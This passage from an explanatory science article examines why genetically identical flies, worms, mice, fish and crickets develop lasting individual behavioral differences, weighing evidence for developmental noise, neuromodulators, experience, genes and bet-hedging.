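The team tested 103 flies, then imaged each one's brain and compared 36 measures of behavior with 37 anatomical features. The strongest correlation, −0.67, was between the asymmetry of the fibers in the medulla and the width of a fly's path. Flies with more asymmetric wiring walked straighter, and asymmetry explained about 45 percent of the variance in path width. A search this broad tends to exaggerate the strongest correlation it finds, but one of this size in 103 animals is far larger than chance would produce even in 1,332 comparisons.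 No anatomical feature could have explained all the variance, because repeated tests of the same fly's path correlate at only about 0.75.

Three manipulations support a causal link:

- Silencing the neurons made flies worse at heading for the stripes, and the correlation between wiring and path width disappeared (r = −0.002).
- Depriving flies of sight in one eye, which makes visual input uneven, narrowed their paths. The researchers first reported this for the 20 widest walkers out of 79. Flies chosen for extreme scores would have moved about a quarter of the way back to the average anyway, but the effect also held in the whole group.
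- In the final version of the study, the team induced asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons themselves, and this too improved the flies' orientation.

The last of these is the most important because it changes the proposed cause directly. The researchers found the physical difference, had a mechanism for how chance produces it, and could alter behavior by imposing it, so they did not have to infer developmental noise by ruling out other causes. In the clonal raider ant, by contrast, the leftward or rightward tilt in the brain still has no known effect on behavior.

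### Odor preference

Churgin and colleagues looked for a similar predictor in the sense of smell. They gave isogenic flies a choice between two unpleasant odors and recorded which one each fly preferred. Then they held each fly's head still under a microscope and measured how its neurons responded to 12 odors, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

A fly's receptor neurons detect odors and signal to projection neurons, which carry the signals deeper into the brain. The two types of neuron meet in about 50 small clusters, one for each type of receptor. The researchers reduced the responses in five of these clusters to a few summary patterns. They used one group of flies to find the pattern that best predicted preference, then tested it on flies they measured several weeks later. They did the same for the density of Bruchpilot, a protein found where receptor neurons release their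 signals, but in only four clusters.

| Predictor of preference | Flies | Variance explained | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection neuron activity, first group | 47 | 15% | 0.006 |
| Projection neuron activity, new group | 22 | 31% | 0.007 |
| Bruchpilot density, first group | 22 | 22% | 0.03 |
| Bruchpilot density, new group | 31 | 8% | 0.13 |

The result for projection neurons held up in new animals, which is rare in this kind of work. But with 22 flies, the 31 percent could plausibly be anything from 3 to 63 percent. Across all 69 flies it was 20 percent. Most of the prediction came from the difference in response between two of the clusters, and flies that responded more strongly in one of these than in the other tended to prefer the same odor. Bruchpilot was a weaker predictor, explaining about 9 percent across all 53 flies, and the check on new flies was inconclusive.

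Measurements of both behavior and brain activity are noisy. Churgin and colleagues estimate that projection neuron activity would explain 46 percent of the variance in preference if there were no such noise and the flies did not change during the experiment. The uncertainty range is 6 to 90 percent, so the corrected figure adds little.

The neurons are unlikely to have differed because the flies had just smelled different odors. The team exposed 27 other flies, which had no choice of odor, to the sequences that earlier flies had chosen. Their brain activity did not predict which sequence they had experienced (it explained 2 percent of the variance).

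In 35 flies, receptor neuron activity explained at most 3 percent of the variance in preference. The researchers infer that individuality arises at the connection between receptor and projection neurons. This is reasonable, but the samples are small and a standard comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the receptor neurons may account for some of the difference in preference.

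A computer simulation gives the idea some further support. Churgin and colleagues modeled this part of the brain with 3,062 neurons, using the wiring map of one fly, and then added chance variation in different places. Variation in the receptor neurons or in the density of their connections produced patterns like those in living flies, but variation in the local neurons that link the clusters did not. The simulation shows that such variation could be sufficient, but nobody altered these connections in a fly to see whether its preference changed. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the dorsal cluster neurons, where intervention supports the correlation.

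Churgin and colleagues also don't claim to know where the chance variation starts. They mention possibilities ranging from the random motion of molecules to how full the food vial was. How full the vial was would be a difference in environment, so unnoticed differences in conditions are a problem with isogenic flies, as they are with clonal fish.

### Worms that roam and worms that stay

On a patch of bacteria, a *C. elegans* worm alternates between staying in one area (dwelling) and exploring (roaming). According to the review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, dwelling probably lets the worm eat as much as possible, while roaming can lead it to better food at the risk of missing what is already there.

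Stern, Kirst and Bargmann (2017) asked whether genetically identical worms differ in this balance throughout development. They kept each worm alone with its own food and filmed it from hatching to adulthood. All worms roam more at some ages than at others, so the researchers compared each worm with the others at the same point in development. A worm has a persistent roaming bias if it roams more than the others, or less, in one period after another.

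Suppose a recording has 50 periods, and each worm gets a percentile rank for roaming in each. If the periods were independent, a worm with no bias would average about the 50th percentile, with a standard deviation of 4 percentile points, so an average at the 65th percentile would be more than three standard deviations higher. But one long bout of roaming can fill several neighboring periods, so high ranks that persist from one larval stage to the next are better evidence of a bias than a run of high ranks within a single stage.

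Some worms did show such lasting biases, which depended partly on serotonin. Serotonin is a neuromodulator, a chemical that alters how whole circuits respond instead of passing a message from one neuron to the next. Worms with a defective *tph-1* gene cannot make it, and they showed much less individual consistency. According to Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz, removing any of several serotonin receptors also changed individual roaming across development.

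Removing serotonin changes how much the worms differ from one another. Normal worms may differ because chance gives them different levels of serotonin signaling, but they could equally differ for some other reason, with serotonin amplifying the difference. The mutants lack serotonin from the start, so their behavior can't show at what age it is needed. The mutation might also simply push all worms toward roaming, which would leave them less room to differ and make their ranks depend more on momentary chance.

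Feeding history may also cause the original difference. According to the foraging review, worms that have gone hungry dwell more for a long time after they find food again. A newly hatched worm that happened to take longer to find its first meal might therefore behave differently for hours, and this would look like an inborn bias to researchers who assumed that conditions were identical.

In *Early-life experience reorganizes neuromodulatory regulation of stage-specific behavioral responses and individuality dimensions*, Ali Nasser, Harel and Stern (2023) starved worms early in life and then followed each one through development. The effects appeared at early stages, largely disappeared at intermediate ones, and returned at late ones. Dopamine, another neuromodulator, hid the effects at the intermediate stages, while serotonin increased the worms' sensitivity to early starvation at the early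 and late stages.

The team also found that individual worms varied along several dimensions, so one number is not enough to describe how they differ. Early starvation changed the amount of variation in some dimensions but not in others. A later study, *Mapping the developmental structure of stereotyped and individual-unique behavioral spaces*, used software to find patterns of behavior without defining roaming in advance. It again detected the effects of losing serotonin, which makes it less likely that the original result depended on how the researchers had defined roaming. The various mutations affected individual consistency more strongly at some ages than at others.

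### Serotonin does not always work in one direction

Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz report that feeding fruit flies serotonin made them more alike in their preference for light, whereas results from the worm mutants alone might suggest that serotonin makes individuals more different.

Turning gives yet another answer. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, researchers raised male flies either with spiders or without them and ran them through Y-mazes. They measured the spread as the median distance of the flies' scores from the middle score of their group:

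| Rearing and treatment | Flies | Spread of turn bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without spiders | 143 | 0.08 |
| With spiders | 153 | 0.11 |
| With spiders, plus a serotonin inhibitor | 140 | 0.10 |
| With spiders, plus serotonin | 116 | 0.12 |

Flies raised with spiders varied more in their behavior than flies raised without them (p = 0.006), unlike Amazon mollies raised with a predator. The serotonin inhibitor reduced variation among the spider-exposed flies (p = 0.021), but it removed only about a third of the increase. Extra serotonin made no clear difference. The inhibitor had no significant effect on flies raised without spiders (p = 0.12). This does not establish that it works only after exposure to a predator, because the two p-values are too close to show that the groups responded differently.

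Whether serotonin increases or decreases variation among individuals thus depends on the behavior, and perhaps on the animal's history. The evidence that it affects variation at all is stronger, because it comes from interventions in two very different species. The evidence that chemical signaling causes an individual's bias is less direct. To show this, researchers would have to measure serotonin signaling in young worms and use it to predict which of them will roam. The dorsal cluster neurons already provide that kind of evidence for wiring, since a chance difference in how a fly's brain develops can give the fly a lasting habit that its offspring do not inherit.

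## Inbred mice: individuality in a shared enclosure

Inbred mice that share an enclosure may each have different experiences there, which may then change their brains. In the flies, by contrast, the difference in wiring came before the habit. To test whether experience has this effect in mice, researchers have kept groups of inbred mice together for months and recorded where each one went.

### Decades of standardization

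Laboratories have long tried to make their animals alike, first by inbreeding and then by standardizing food, light, temperature and cages, but Klaus Gärtner concluded that this had largely failed. The epidemiologist Davey Smith (2011) recounts in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’* that inbred laboratory rats varied almost as much as wild rats in many traits, although the wild rats lived in far more varied conditions. Gärtner attributed the remaining variation, including 70 to 80 percent of the variance in body weight, to his third component.

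Gärtner's experiments with split embryos also tested the influence of the womb. The behavioral geneticist Robert Plomin (2024) explains in *Nonshared environment* that Gärtner put some pairs of identical mouse embryos into one foster mother and divided other pairs between two. Twins from the same womb were no more alike than twins from different wombs. Plomin infers that prenatal conditions have negligible systematic effects, but the result shows only that differences between foster mothers matter little. Two embryos in one womb still lie in different positions, and this comparison can't detect influences that differ as much within a womb as between wombs.

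Sewall Wright had found similar residual variation in guinea pigs by 1920. He and his student Herman Chase later compared a random-bred stock with an inbred strain. Heredity accounted for 40 percent of the variance in coat pattern in the random-bred stock and none in the inbred strain. Factors that littermates did not share accounted for 52 percent in the random-bred stock and 89 percent in the inbred strain. If the hereditary variance were removed from the random-bred stock, these unshared factors would account for 52 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 87 percent. That is close to the inbred figure, so inbreeding seems to have removed the genetic variation and left everything else much as it was. Wright and Chase also graded the coats independently and found that grading errors contributed little.

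Mice in standard housing also differ in behavior. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* describes 40 inbred females that lived under one strict regime, with the same caretaker and the same order of testing. Researchers measured how far each mouse walked in an open arena at 85 and 120 days of age. The two distances correlated at 0.36, which is also an estimate of repeatability (R) and is close to the average repeatability of animal behavior. With only 40 mice, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.60.

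What the third component consists of is unsettled. Oey and Whitelaw (2012) described *Gartner's 'third component'* as "still an open question".

### Forty mice in one enclosure

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Julia Freund, Gerd Kempermann and colleagues put 40 genetically identical inbred female mice, drawn from as many litters as possible, into one large enclosure at about five weeks of age. The enclosure had several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded its movements for three months.

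The researchers summarized these movements as roaming entropy, which measures how evenly a mouse covers the enclosure, not how active it is. Like the measure of variety in the mollies' movements, it uses Shannon entropy, but each pᵢ is now the probability of finding the mouse at antenna i. With 20 antennas, the maximum is again 3.0. A mouse that runs back and forth between two antennas all night has an entropy of only 0.69, however far it runs.

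The team averaged each mouse's roaming entropy over each of four 24-day periods and kept a running total of these averages. The variance between the mice's totals was 22 times as large after the fourth period as after the first. Running totals spread apart even when behavior doesn't change, so this increase alone doesn't show that the mice's behavior diverged. If every mouse kept a fixed level of roaming entropy, each total after four periods would be four times the first value, and the variance would be 16 times as large. The variances are rounded to 0.001 and 0.022, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 14 to 45.

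Better evidence that the mice changed is that their early differences did not reliably predict how fast each mouse's total grew (p = 0.074). If each mouse's level had been fixed, its first period would have predicted this perfectly. Most of the final differences therefore arose during the three months.

*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids the problem with running totals by using separate averages for four blocks of 21 nights. Its 38 females again grew less alike. Some kept roaming widely, while others gradually covered less of the enclosure. The researchers compared 15 "flat" roamers with 15 "down" roamers, but these convenient labels for two parts of a range don't show that there are two natural types.

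### Exploration and new neurons

Adult mice continue to produce neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. Three weeks before the end of the 2013 experiment, the researchers injected the mice with a substance that labels dividing cells, and later counted the labeled cells that had become neurons. The number of new neurons correlated with cumulative roaming entropy (r = 0.46). Exploration thus accounted for about 21 percent of the variance in that number, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 45 percent.

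That figure may be somewhat too high, because Freund and colleagues tried several measures, which tends to favor those that happen to correlate strongly in one group of animals. They began with the total number of antenna contacts, which measures the amount of movement, and found no clear relation with new neurons (r = 0.13), so they looked for a measure more likely to show one. An estimate of distance traveled, which left out repeated contacts, also gave a weaker correlation (r = 0.35).

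The correlation between exploration and new neurons can't establish that "Experience leads to the growth of new brain cells", the subtitle of Medical Xpress' *How individuality develops?* (2013). Exploring may help new neurons survive, but mice with more new neurons may also cope better with unfamiliar places and therefore roam further. Stress or social rank could also affect both.

The timing seems to favor exploration as the cause, because most of the roaming happened before the labeled neurons existed. However, a mouse that produced many neurons near the end may have been producing many all along.

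Mice that the researchers had randomly assigned to ordinary cages ended up with fewer new neurons on average, so living in the enclosure increases the number of new neurons. But differences in exploration may not be why some mice in the enclosure have more new neurons than others. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* treats the causal role of new neurons in individuality as a key open question. Researchers could test this role by blocking the production of new neurons in some mice and checking whether those mice still come to behave differently from one another. To test whether exploration affects the number of new neurons, they could limit how much of the enclosure some mice can explore.

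### Which differences grow

The 2013 experiment had only a small control group, which made it hard to tell whether the enclosure had increased the differences between mice. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 40 inbred females to one enriched enclosure and 40 to standard cages of five (*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, 2018). After 15 weeks, they compared the averages and variances of the two groups on 28 measures.

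| Measure | Average in enriched mice | Differences between enriched mice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent exploring objects | No clear change | Larger |
| New neurons in the hippocampus | Higher | Larger |
| Thickness of the motor cortex | No clear change | Larger |
| Balance on a rotating rod | Better | Larger at first, then similar |
| Distance walked in an open arena | Higher on day 1, lower on day 2 | No clear change |
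| Body weight | Lower | No clear change |
| Blood cholesterol | Lower | No clear change |

Enrichment seems to increase differences in how mice interact with their surroundings more than differences in their bodies generally. Enriched mice also differed more from one another in how evenly they covered the open arena on the second day. In the hippocampus, the survival of new cells became more variable, but the rate at which precursor cells divided did not.

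The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others. With 28 measures and no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce one or two positive results. The result for new neurons (p = 0.00004) is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the average number also rose, and variances often grow along with averages. The object exploration result doesn't have this second problem, because the median stayed about the same while some enriched mice explored for much longer than any control.

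The negative results are less secure. Körholz and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a variance 2.5 times as large, so they could easily have missed a smaller increase in, for example, the variance of body weight.

They also found no correlation between new neurons and the results of any of their behavioral tests, including roaming entropy in the open arena. This fails to support the 2013 result but doesn't directly contradict it, since a short test in an empty arena measures something different from three months of tracking in the home enclosure.

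Because the researchers assigned the housing at random, the study provides stronger evidence that living conditions can increase individuality than the 2013 correlation does. But all the enriched mice lived in the same enclosure, so the result could partly reflect what happened in that particular group. The enclosure also provided more space, objects and companions at once. Company alone does not necessarily increase individuality. Young mollies that had lived with siblings later differed from one another no more than those raised alone.

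### When the group changes

Torquet, Marti and colleagues (2018), in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, studied how a group affects its members by rearranging the group. They kept male inbred mice in groups of roughly 10 to 20 in an enclosure called Souris City. To drink, a mouse had to pass alone through a gate into a T-shaped maze and choose the left or right arm. In the shared area, the mice developed stable profiles, largely keeping their ranking over successive sessions in traits such as time spent alone and the tendency to lead or follow in chases.

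Mice also differed in the maze, where one arm offered sugar water and the other plain water. The researchers swapped the bottles every three or four days and scored each animal by

switch rate = 100 − 2 × |percentage of left turns − 50|

A mouse that always turns left scores 0, one that turns left 80 percent of the time scores 40, and one that uses both arms equally scores 100. The score's name is slightly misleading, because a mouse that went left for the first half of its trials and right for the second would also score 100. Nineteen of the 86 mice (22 percent) were low switchers that kept visiting the same arm wherever the sugar was. They also spent more time in the nest and feeding areas and with several other mice.

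After the behavioral tests, Torquet and colleagues anesthetized the mice and recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and motivation. In low switchers, these neurons fired faster and more often in bursts.

In the regrouping experiment, the researchers took 29 mice from two enclosures and put the lowest switchers together in one enclosure and the highest switchers together in the other. Some mice therefore stayed (residents), while others moved (incomers). Three weeks later, each new group again contained low, intermediate and high switchers. On average, incomers switched less than before and residents switched more.

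The return of the full range is weak evidence for social influence. The researchers had grouped the mice by a noisy score, and extreme scores usually move toward the average on a second measurement, so some of the range would have returned anyway. But that shift toward the average can't explain the gap between residents and incomers, because low switchers that moved and low switchers that stayed started with similar scores.

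Both kinds of mice got new companions, but only the newcomers also got a new enclosure. The difference between them could come from joining an established group, from losing a familiar territory, or from both. Moving an intact group to a new enclosure would help separate these explanations.

The evidence for a change in dopamine activity is less direct. Incomers' neurons fired faster than residents', as expected from the incomers' lower switch rates, but the researchers did not record from the same animals before the move. The statistical test also compared cells rather than mice. Cells from one mouse are likely to resemble one another, so the very small p-value overstates the evidence.

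Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat a mouse's profile as fixed by its development. A male's behavior in the maze was stable while his circumstances stayed the same, but it changed within three weeks after the researchers broke up the group. He made these choices alone, so the breakup affected more than his direct interactions with other mice. An estimate of repeatability (R) from an undisturbed group would therefore partly measure the stability of the animals' social positions. Males may be especially sensitive to such changes because, as Körholz and colleagues note, they form stronger hierarchies than females.

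### Chance or unmeasured experience

Twin researchers divide the variation in a human trait into genetic effects, shared environment (which makes siblings alike) and nonshared environment. Nonshared environment is whatever remains, including everything that makes identical twins differ. Plomin puts it at half or more of the variance in mental disorders and their milder symptoms. He suspects that much of it, despite the name, is chance within the body and brain rather than outside events such as an accident or a harsh teacher.

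Plomin begins his argument with the search for environmental influences. In 1987, he and Denise Daniels proposed looking for experiences that differ between siblings, such as unequal treatment by parents. They called the alternative, that the important experiences are unsystematic, the "gloomy prospect." According to Plomin, thirty years of research have identified influences that explain only 1 to 2 percent of the variance in psychopathology. In one analysis of 4,000 pairs of twins, parents' ratings of many aspects of the environment, from preschool to adolescence, predicted 0.2 percent of the nonshared variation in behavior problems at age 21.

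Plomin then cites evidence from clones: inbred mice in standardized cages differ widely, mostly within litters rather than between them, and Amazon mollies differ on their first day in isolation. Since these animals differ even in nearly identical surroundings, the cause may lie inside them. He suggests possibilities such as epigenetic changes and mutations that arise in body cells. He uses "random" to mean unpredictable, and stresses that a random event can have lasting effects.

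The clones show that internal chance could produce lasting differences, but not how much it contributes to differences between people. When a laboratory removes most differences in genes and conditions, chance will account for a large share of the remaining variation, even if the amount is small. Gärtner's comparison with wild rats is more informative because it concerns the amount of variation, not just the share due to chance.

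Measurement error also makes nonshared environment look larger. Suppose nonshared environment appears to account for 50 percent of the variance in a questionnaire score, but 20 percent of the total variance is measurement error. Chance and experience together then account for only 30 percent.

Plomin acknowledges that a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that the effect is absent. Experiences that nobody records are grouped with chance in the unexplained variation. About a fifth of the variation in new neurons among Freund's mice was related to where the mice went, but without radio tags, all of it would have looked random. A mother's care can also go unrecorded. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, pups of less attentive mothers varied more among themselves, perhaps because they left the nest more and had more varied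 experiences.

Standardization can also miss conditions that matter. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* describes how John Crabbe and colleagues tested eight inbred strains of mice in three laboratories, after matching conditions from the light cycle to the brand of food. The results still differed strikingly between laboratories, though this doesn't explain why mice within one laboratory differ from each other.

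None of this refutes Plomin, because chance may have made one mouse in the enclosure explore more than another. Explaining the difference by unmeasured experience also has a weakness, because some condition always remains unmeasured and no failed search can rule it out. Interventions are more useful than subtracting more known causes. Imposing a difference in wiring changed behavior in flies, which supports internal chance as a cause. Randomly assigning mice to an enriched enclosure widened some differences, which supports experience.

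An experience can also be a chance event. Davey Smith imagines how a woman who has smoked for 93 years might have escaped lung cancer. In his example, the postman called at a particular minute, a gust of wind made her cough as she opened the door, and the cough dislodged an abnormal cell. The cause would be environmental, but nobody could have predicted it by studying her life.

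## What the animal cases share and where they differ

In all five main cases, animals with nearly the same genes differ from one another in lasting ways. The cases are much less alike in how the differences arise and whether a group benefits from them.

| | Clonal raider ants | Amazon mollies | Fruit flies | *C. elegans* worms | Inbred mice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How identical? | Clones | Clones | Inbred lines | Self-fertilizing line | Inbred strains |
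| Earliest differences found | In working adults | First day of life | In adults, though wiring forms earlier | During larval growth | About five weeks of age, when tracking began |
| Do the differences grow? | With group size; unknown over a lifetime | In some studies | Biases drift | They persist, more clearly at some ages | Yes, over months in an enclosure |
| Role of social contact | Roles depend on nestmates | Not needed | No sign that it matters | Not needed | Regrouping changed males' choices |
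| Best causal evidence | Changing group size or mix changes behavior | None on the original source | Imposed wiring asymmetry changes behavior | Loss of serotonin reduces consistency | Randomly assigned enrichment widens some differences |
| Do roles benefit the group? | Larger groups do better, but the part due to roles is untested | No roles studied | No roles studied | No roles studied | Not tested |

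### Before birth or after

The mollies differed on their first day, while the mice grew apart over months, but each team found differences in the period it was able to observe. The mice were already five weeks old when tracking began, and the fish lived in plain compartments that gave them little chance to have different experiences.

Part of the contrast between mollies and mice is probably real. A molly's speed in its first week strongly predicted its speed in the tenth, but early differences among the mice did not reliably predict how they would diverge. Researchers could test whether the animals or their surroundings explain this contrast by filming mollies alone for a week and then releasing them together into one large, varied tank. If the initial speed ranking disappeared, mollies would look much more like mice.

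Whether differences among mollies grow after birth also depends on how one defines growth. In the 2026 predator experiment, repeatability (R) rose over four weeks for both swimming speed and refuge use, but Gallagher and colleagues found no clear change in the variance between fish for swimming speed. Variation within each fish was much higher on the first day than later, and for refuge use it fell sharply after the first week. Such a fall raises R even if the fish become no more different from one another. If the variance between fish stays at 3 while the variance within them drops from 12 to 3, R rises from 0.20 to 0.50. In the 2022 study, however, Laskowski and colleagues found that the variance between fish did increase.

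Flies show both patterns, with asymmetries that arise during brain development and biases that drift in adult life. The terms "before birth" and "after birth" therefore describe influences better than they describe species.

### Personal biases and shared work

A fly that prefers left turns shows that preference even when it is alone in a maze. If an experimenter removed every such fly from a population, the remaining flies would have no reason to turn left more often.

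In the fixed-threshold model, removing some ants changes the role of the rest without changing their thresholds, because unmet demand raises the stimulus. In the earlier example of a large colony, sensitive ants forage 52 percent of the time and the others 8 percent. If an experimenter removed the sensitive half, along with half of the larvae, the remaining ants would have to forage 30 percent of the time to meet the same demand per ant.

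The ants respond to a shared demand, so their roles are complementary, unlike the biases of the flies. The mice in Souris City fall between the two. A male's choices in the maze changed when his group changed, but nobody has shown that mice with different profiles worked together on a shared task.

### How much genes matter: the cricket comparison

Sweep and colleagues published their comparison of inbred and outbred crickets in *Biology Letters* in October 2026. They tested 188 crickets from five inbred lines and 50 from a single outbred line in 611 trials. In each trial, a cricket spent 30 seconds under a cup and then had 220 seconds to walk around an arena 30 centimeters square.

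The variance between individuals in distance walked was 23,000 square centimeters in the outbred crickets (95 percent interval 11,000 to 43,000) and 8,100 in the inbred ones (0 to 16,000). The standard deviations of individuals' typical distances were therefore about 150 centimeters and 90 centimeters.

The estimated ratio of inbred to outbred variance was 0.34, so the variance was roughly three times greater in the outbred crickets. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the interval runs from 0 to 1.02 and just includes equal variances. The analysis gives a 97.4 percent probability that the variance was greater in the outbred crickets.

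The study had only one outbred line, which came from crickets caught in California in 2014, while the inbreeding had begun in 2001 with other stock. A peculiarity of that outbred line could therefore look like an effect of genetic variation, and testing more crickets from the same lines would not fix this. The team also tested the lines one after another over almost a year. Dry winter air might have contributed to the high variance in one inbred line, the only one tested in winter, but it does not explain the high variance in the other variable line, which the team tested at the same time as a uniform one.

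The analysis may also understate the contrast, because the main comparison adjusted for body mass and temperature but apparently not for each inbred line's own average. Differences between lines, which are partly genetic, would then count as individuality among inbred crickets. The results for individual lines are consistent with this. If three lines had a variance near zero and two had half the outbred value, the average variance within a line would be about 4,600, well below 8,100.

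Taken at face value, removing nearly all the genetic variation among crickets removed about two-thirds of the lasting differences in how far they walked, so genes matter a great deal to individuality in an ordinary, genetically varied population. The cricket data don't establish that any of these differences remain without genetic variation, because the uncertainty interval for the inbred crickets reaches zero. The evidence that individuality persists without genetic variation comes from the other animals, especially flies, whose individual biases are far larger than chance would produce.

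The two findings are compatible. If genes account for 65 percent of the variance between individuals and other causes for 35 percent, genetically identical animals will differ less but still differ. The individuality of clones is not evidence that genes have little effect, because an experiment that holds genes constant cannot measure their effect.

The gap between fish and crickets is smaller than it first appears, although Sweep and colleagues suggest that clonal species may be unusual. Once Gallagher and colleagues excluded differences between mothers, R for swimming speed among molly sisters was only about 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the inbred crickets. R for refuge use was higher, at about 0.27 by the same definition, so the size of the gap depends on the behavior as well as the species.

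Not every study has found that inbreeding reduces behavioral variation. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (2015), Kain, Zhang and colleagues found that ten generations of sibling mating did not narrow the range of light preferences in a fly line. But that line descended from one wild female and her mate, so it already lacked most of the wild population's genetic variation before the inbreeding began.

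*CD-1 Outbred Mice Produce Less Variable Ultrasonic Vocalizations Than FVB Inbred Mice* (2021) does not contradict the cricket result, because its figures combine lasting differences between pups with changes from day to day. It reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 92 percent for the number of calls by outbred pups and 103 percent for inbred pups. The outbred pups had the larger standard deviation, 128 calls against 110, and had the lower coefficient only because they called more on average.

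### Unavoidable noise

Nongenetic variation may exist simply because developmental noise makes it impossible for two animals to develop identically. The fly's dorsal cluster neurons are good evidence that such noise can produce a lasting habit.

Noise can exist without benefiting the animal, so it is the natural starting assumption. It also explains why individuality appears in animals that live very differently. Chance can affect both a worm feeding alone and a mouse in a crowded enclosure, even if individuality gives them no common evolutionary advantage.

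"Unavoidable" is probably too strong, though, because the degree of variation is heritable in flies, so natural selection could in principle reduce it. Perhaps the drawbacks of greater precision would outweigh the benefits, or the variation does too little harm for selection to act on it. A slight preference for left turns, for example, may hardly affect a fly's survival.

Some researchers think that even turning variation has a use. *Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) reports that, in earlier work by the same group, spiders were less likely to catch flies with more variable turning. The study relates this to erratic escape, in which a predator has trouble anticipating its prey's next move. But when turn biases vary widely across a population, many individual flies are easy to predict, because a fly that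 turns left 90 percent of the time is much more predictable than one that turns left half the time. The variation between flies therefore needs a separate explanation from the unpredictability of each fly.

### Bet-hedging

In bet-hedging, parents produce varied offspring as insurance against an uncertain future. Suppose that a warm-adapted type leaves 3 offspring per individual in a warm year and 0.2 in a cold one, and a cold-adapted type does the reverse. A third type produces half warm-adapted and half cold-adapted offspring, whether the parent was warm-adapted or cold-adapted. Each population starts with 100 individuals, each generation lasts a year, and warm and cold years alternate.

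| Type | Start | After a warm year | After a cold year | After a warm year | After a cold year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-adapted | 100 | 300 | 60 | 180 | 36 |
| Cold-adapted | 100 | 20 | 60 | 12 | 36 |
| Even mix | 100 | 160 | 256 | 410 | 655 |

The warm-adapted type averages (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 offspring per year, but its population is shrinking. Growth multiplies from year to year, so its long-run growth factor is the geometric mean, √(3 × 0.2) = 0.77. The mixed type gets 1.6 every year, so its long-run growth factor is 1.6.

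The mixed type succeeds because each generation starts again with an even split of warm-adapted and cold-adapted animals, which requires that offspring do not inherit their parent's preference. If they did, both kinds would dwindle at 0.77 per year, even in a population that contained both.

*Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* strictly defines bet-hedging as raising the geometric mean while lowering the arithmetic mean. The mix above is a limiting case because it raises the geometric mean without lowering the arithmetic mean. If three years in every five were warm, the warm-adapted type would average 1.88 offspring per year, with a long-run growth factor of 1.02. The mix would still average 1.6 offspring per year, with a growth factor of 1.6, so it would give up some average success for much better long-run growth.

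The warm-adapted type would outgrow an even mix if more than about 77 percent of years were warm. The benefit of mixing also shrinks quickly when good and bad years are less extreme. With 1.2 offspring in good years and 0.9 in bad ones, the specialist grows by a factor of 1.04 a year in the long run and the mix by 1.05, an advantage of only 1 percent for the mix.

An advantage that small may not decide which type survives. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (2025) cites a calculation in which the geometric means differ by about 0.01 and the type more likely to take over can change at a population size of about 100. Wild fly populations are presumably much larger, but some local ones might not be.

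Variation alone is poor evidence for bet-hedging. The review *Adaptive noise* (2013) points out that biologists, especially those who study microbes, often interpret noise as bet-hedging because they observe varied offspring. To support that interpretation, they would also have to show that the variation makes the genotype's success vary less from one generation to the next.

### Light and temperature preferences in flies

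The most detailed case for bet-hedging in animal behavior concerns where flies choose to rest. Kain and colleagues tested 219 flies in tubes with a lit half and a shaded half, recording each fly's position 24 times. The average fly was in the light 32 percent of the time, but individuals differed more than they would if they all shared the same preference. On a temperature gradient, 41 flies preferred an average of 23.1°C, with a standard deviation between flies of 1.4°C. Preferences measured on consecutive days correlated at 0.71 for light and 0.48 for temperature.

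These preferences could affect reproduction because a fly develops faster in warmth but lives longer in cooler places. Kain and colleagues simulated this trade-off over a Boston breeding season. They compared bet-hedging, in which every new fly got a random preference, with adaptive tracking, in which it inherited its mother's preference exactly. Under tracking, the cool spring favored lineages that sought warmth, but those lineages then did worse in the summer. The bet-hedging population was just over 2 percent larger at the end of the season. This advantage disappeared when the simulated temperature stayed constant.

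With real weather and cloud cover from 2007 to 2010, the advantage fell to about 0.2 percent. Bet-hedging won in 68 percent of 3,000 simulated seasons. Simulated flies also did best with an intermediate amount of variation, which gives some support to the idea that selection could maintain it.

One of the simulated strategies, in which flies inherit their mother's preferences exactly, is unrealistically rigid. The simulation also left out flies that adjust their preferences as the weather changes. These flies could outperform both simulated strategies if they adjusted quickly enough and with little loss of fitness.

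Kain and colleagues then checked whether light preference is heritable. Offspring of light-preferring parents were no more drawn to light than offspring of shade-preferring ones (heritability −0.026, with a standard error of 0.048). This fits bet-hedging, but the researchers crossed flies from the inbred line, which has almost no genetic variation and so should show heritability near zero whatever strategy flies follow in the wild. The test is more useful as evidence that parents do not pass on their preferences nongenetically.

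Akhund-Zade, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Wild flies hedge their thermal preference bets in response to seasonal fluctuations*, updated the simulation and used it to predict where in the United States bet-hedging would be advantageous. The predicted annual advantage of bet-hedging was 0.42 percent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and 0.20 percent in Charlottesville, Virginia. In Coral Gables, Florida, a bet-hedging population was predicted to end the year at about 58 percent of the size of a tracking population.

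From June to early November 2018, the team caught wild flies every week at these three sites and measured their temperature preferences. At all three sites, the average preference shifted less than predicted by the model in which flies track the seasons. The evidence against tracking was strongest in Florida, where the model had predicted that tracking would be the better strategy.

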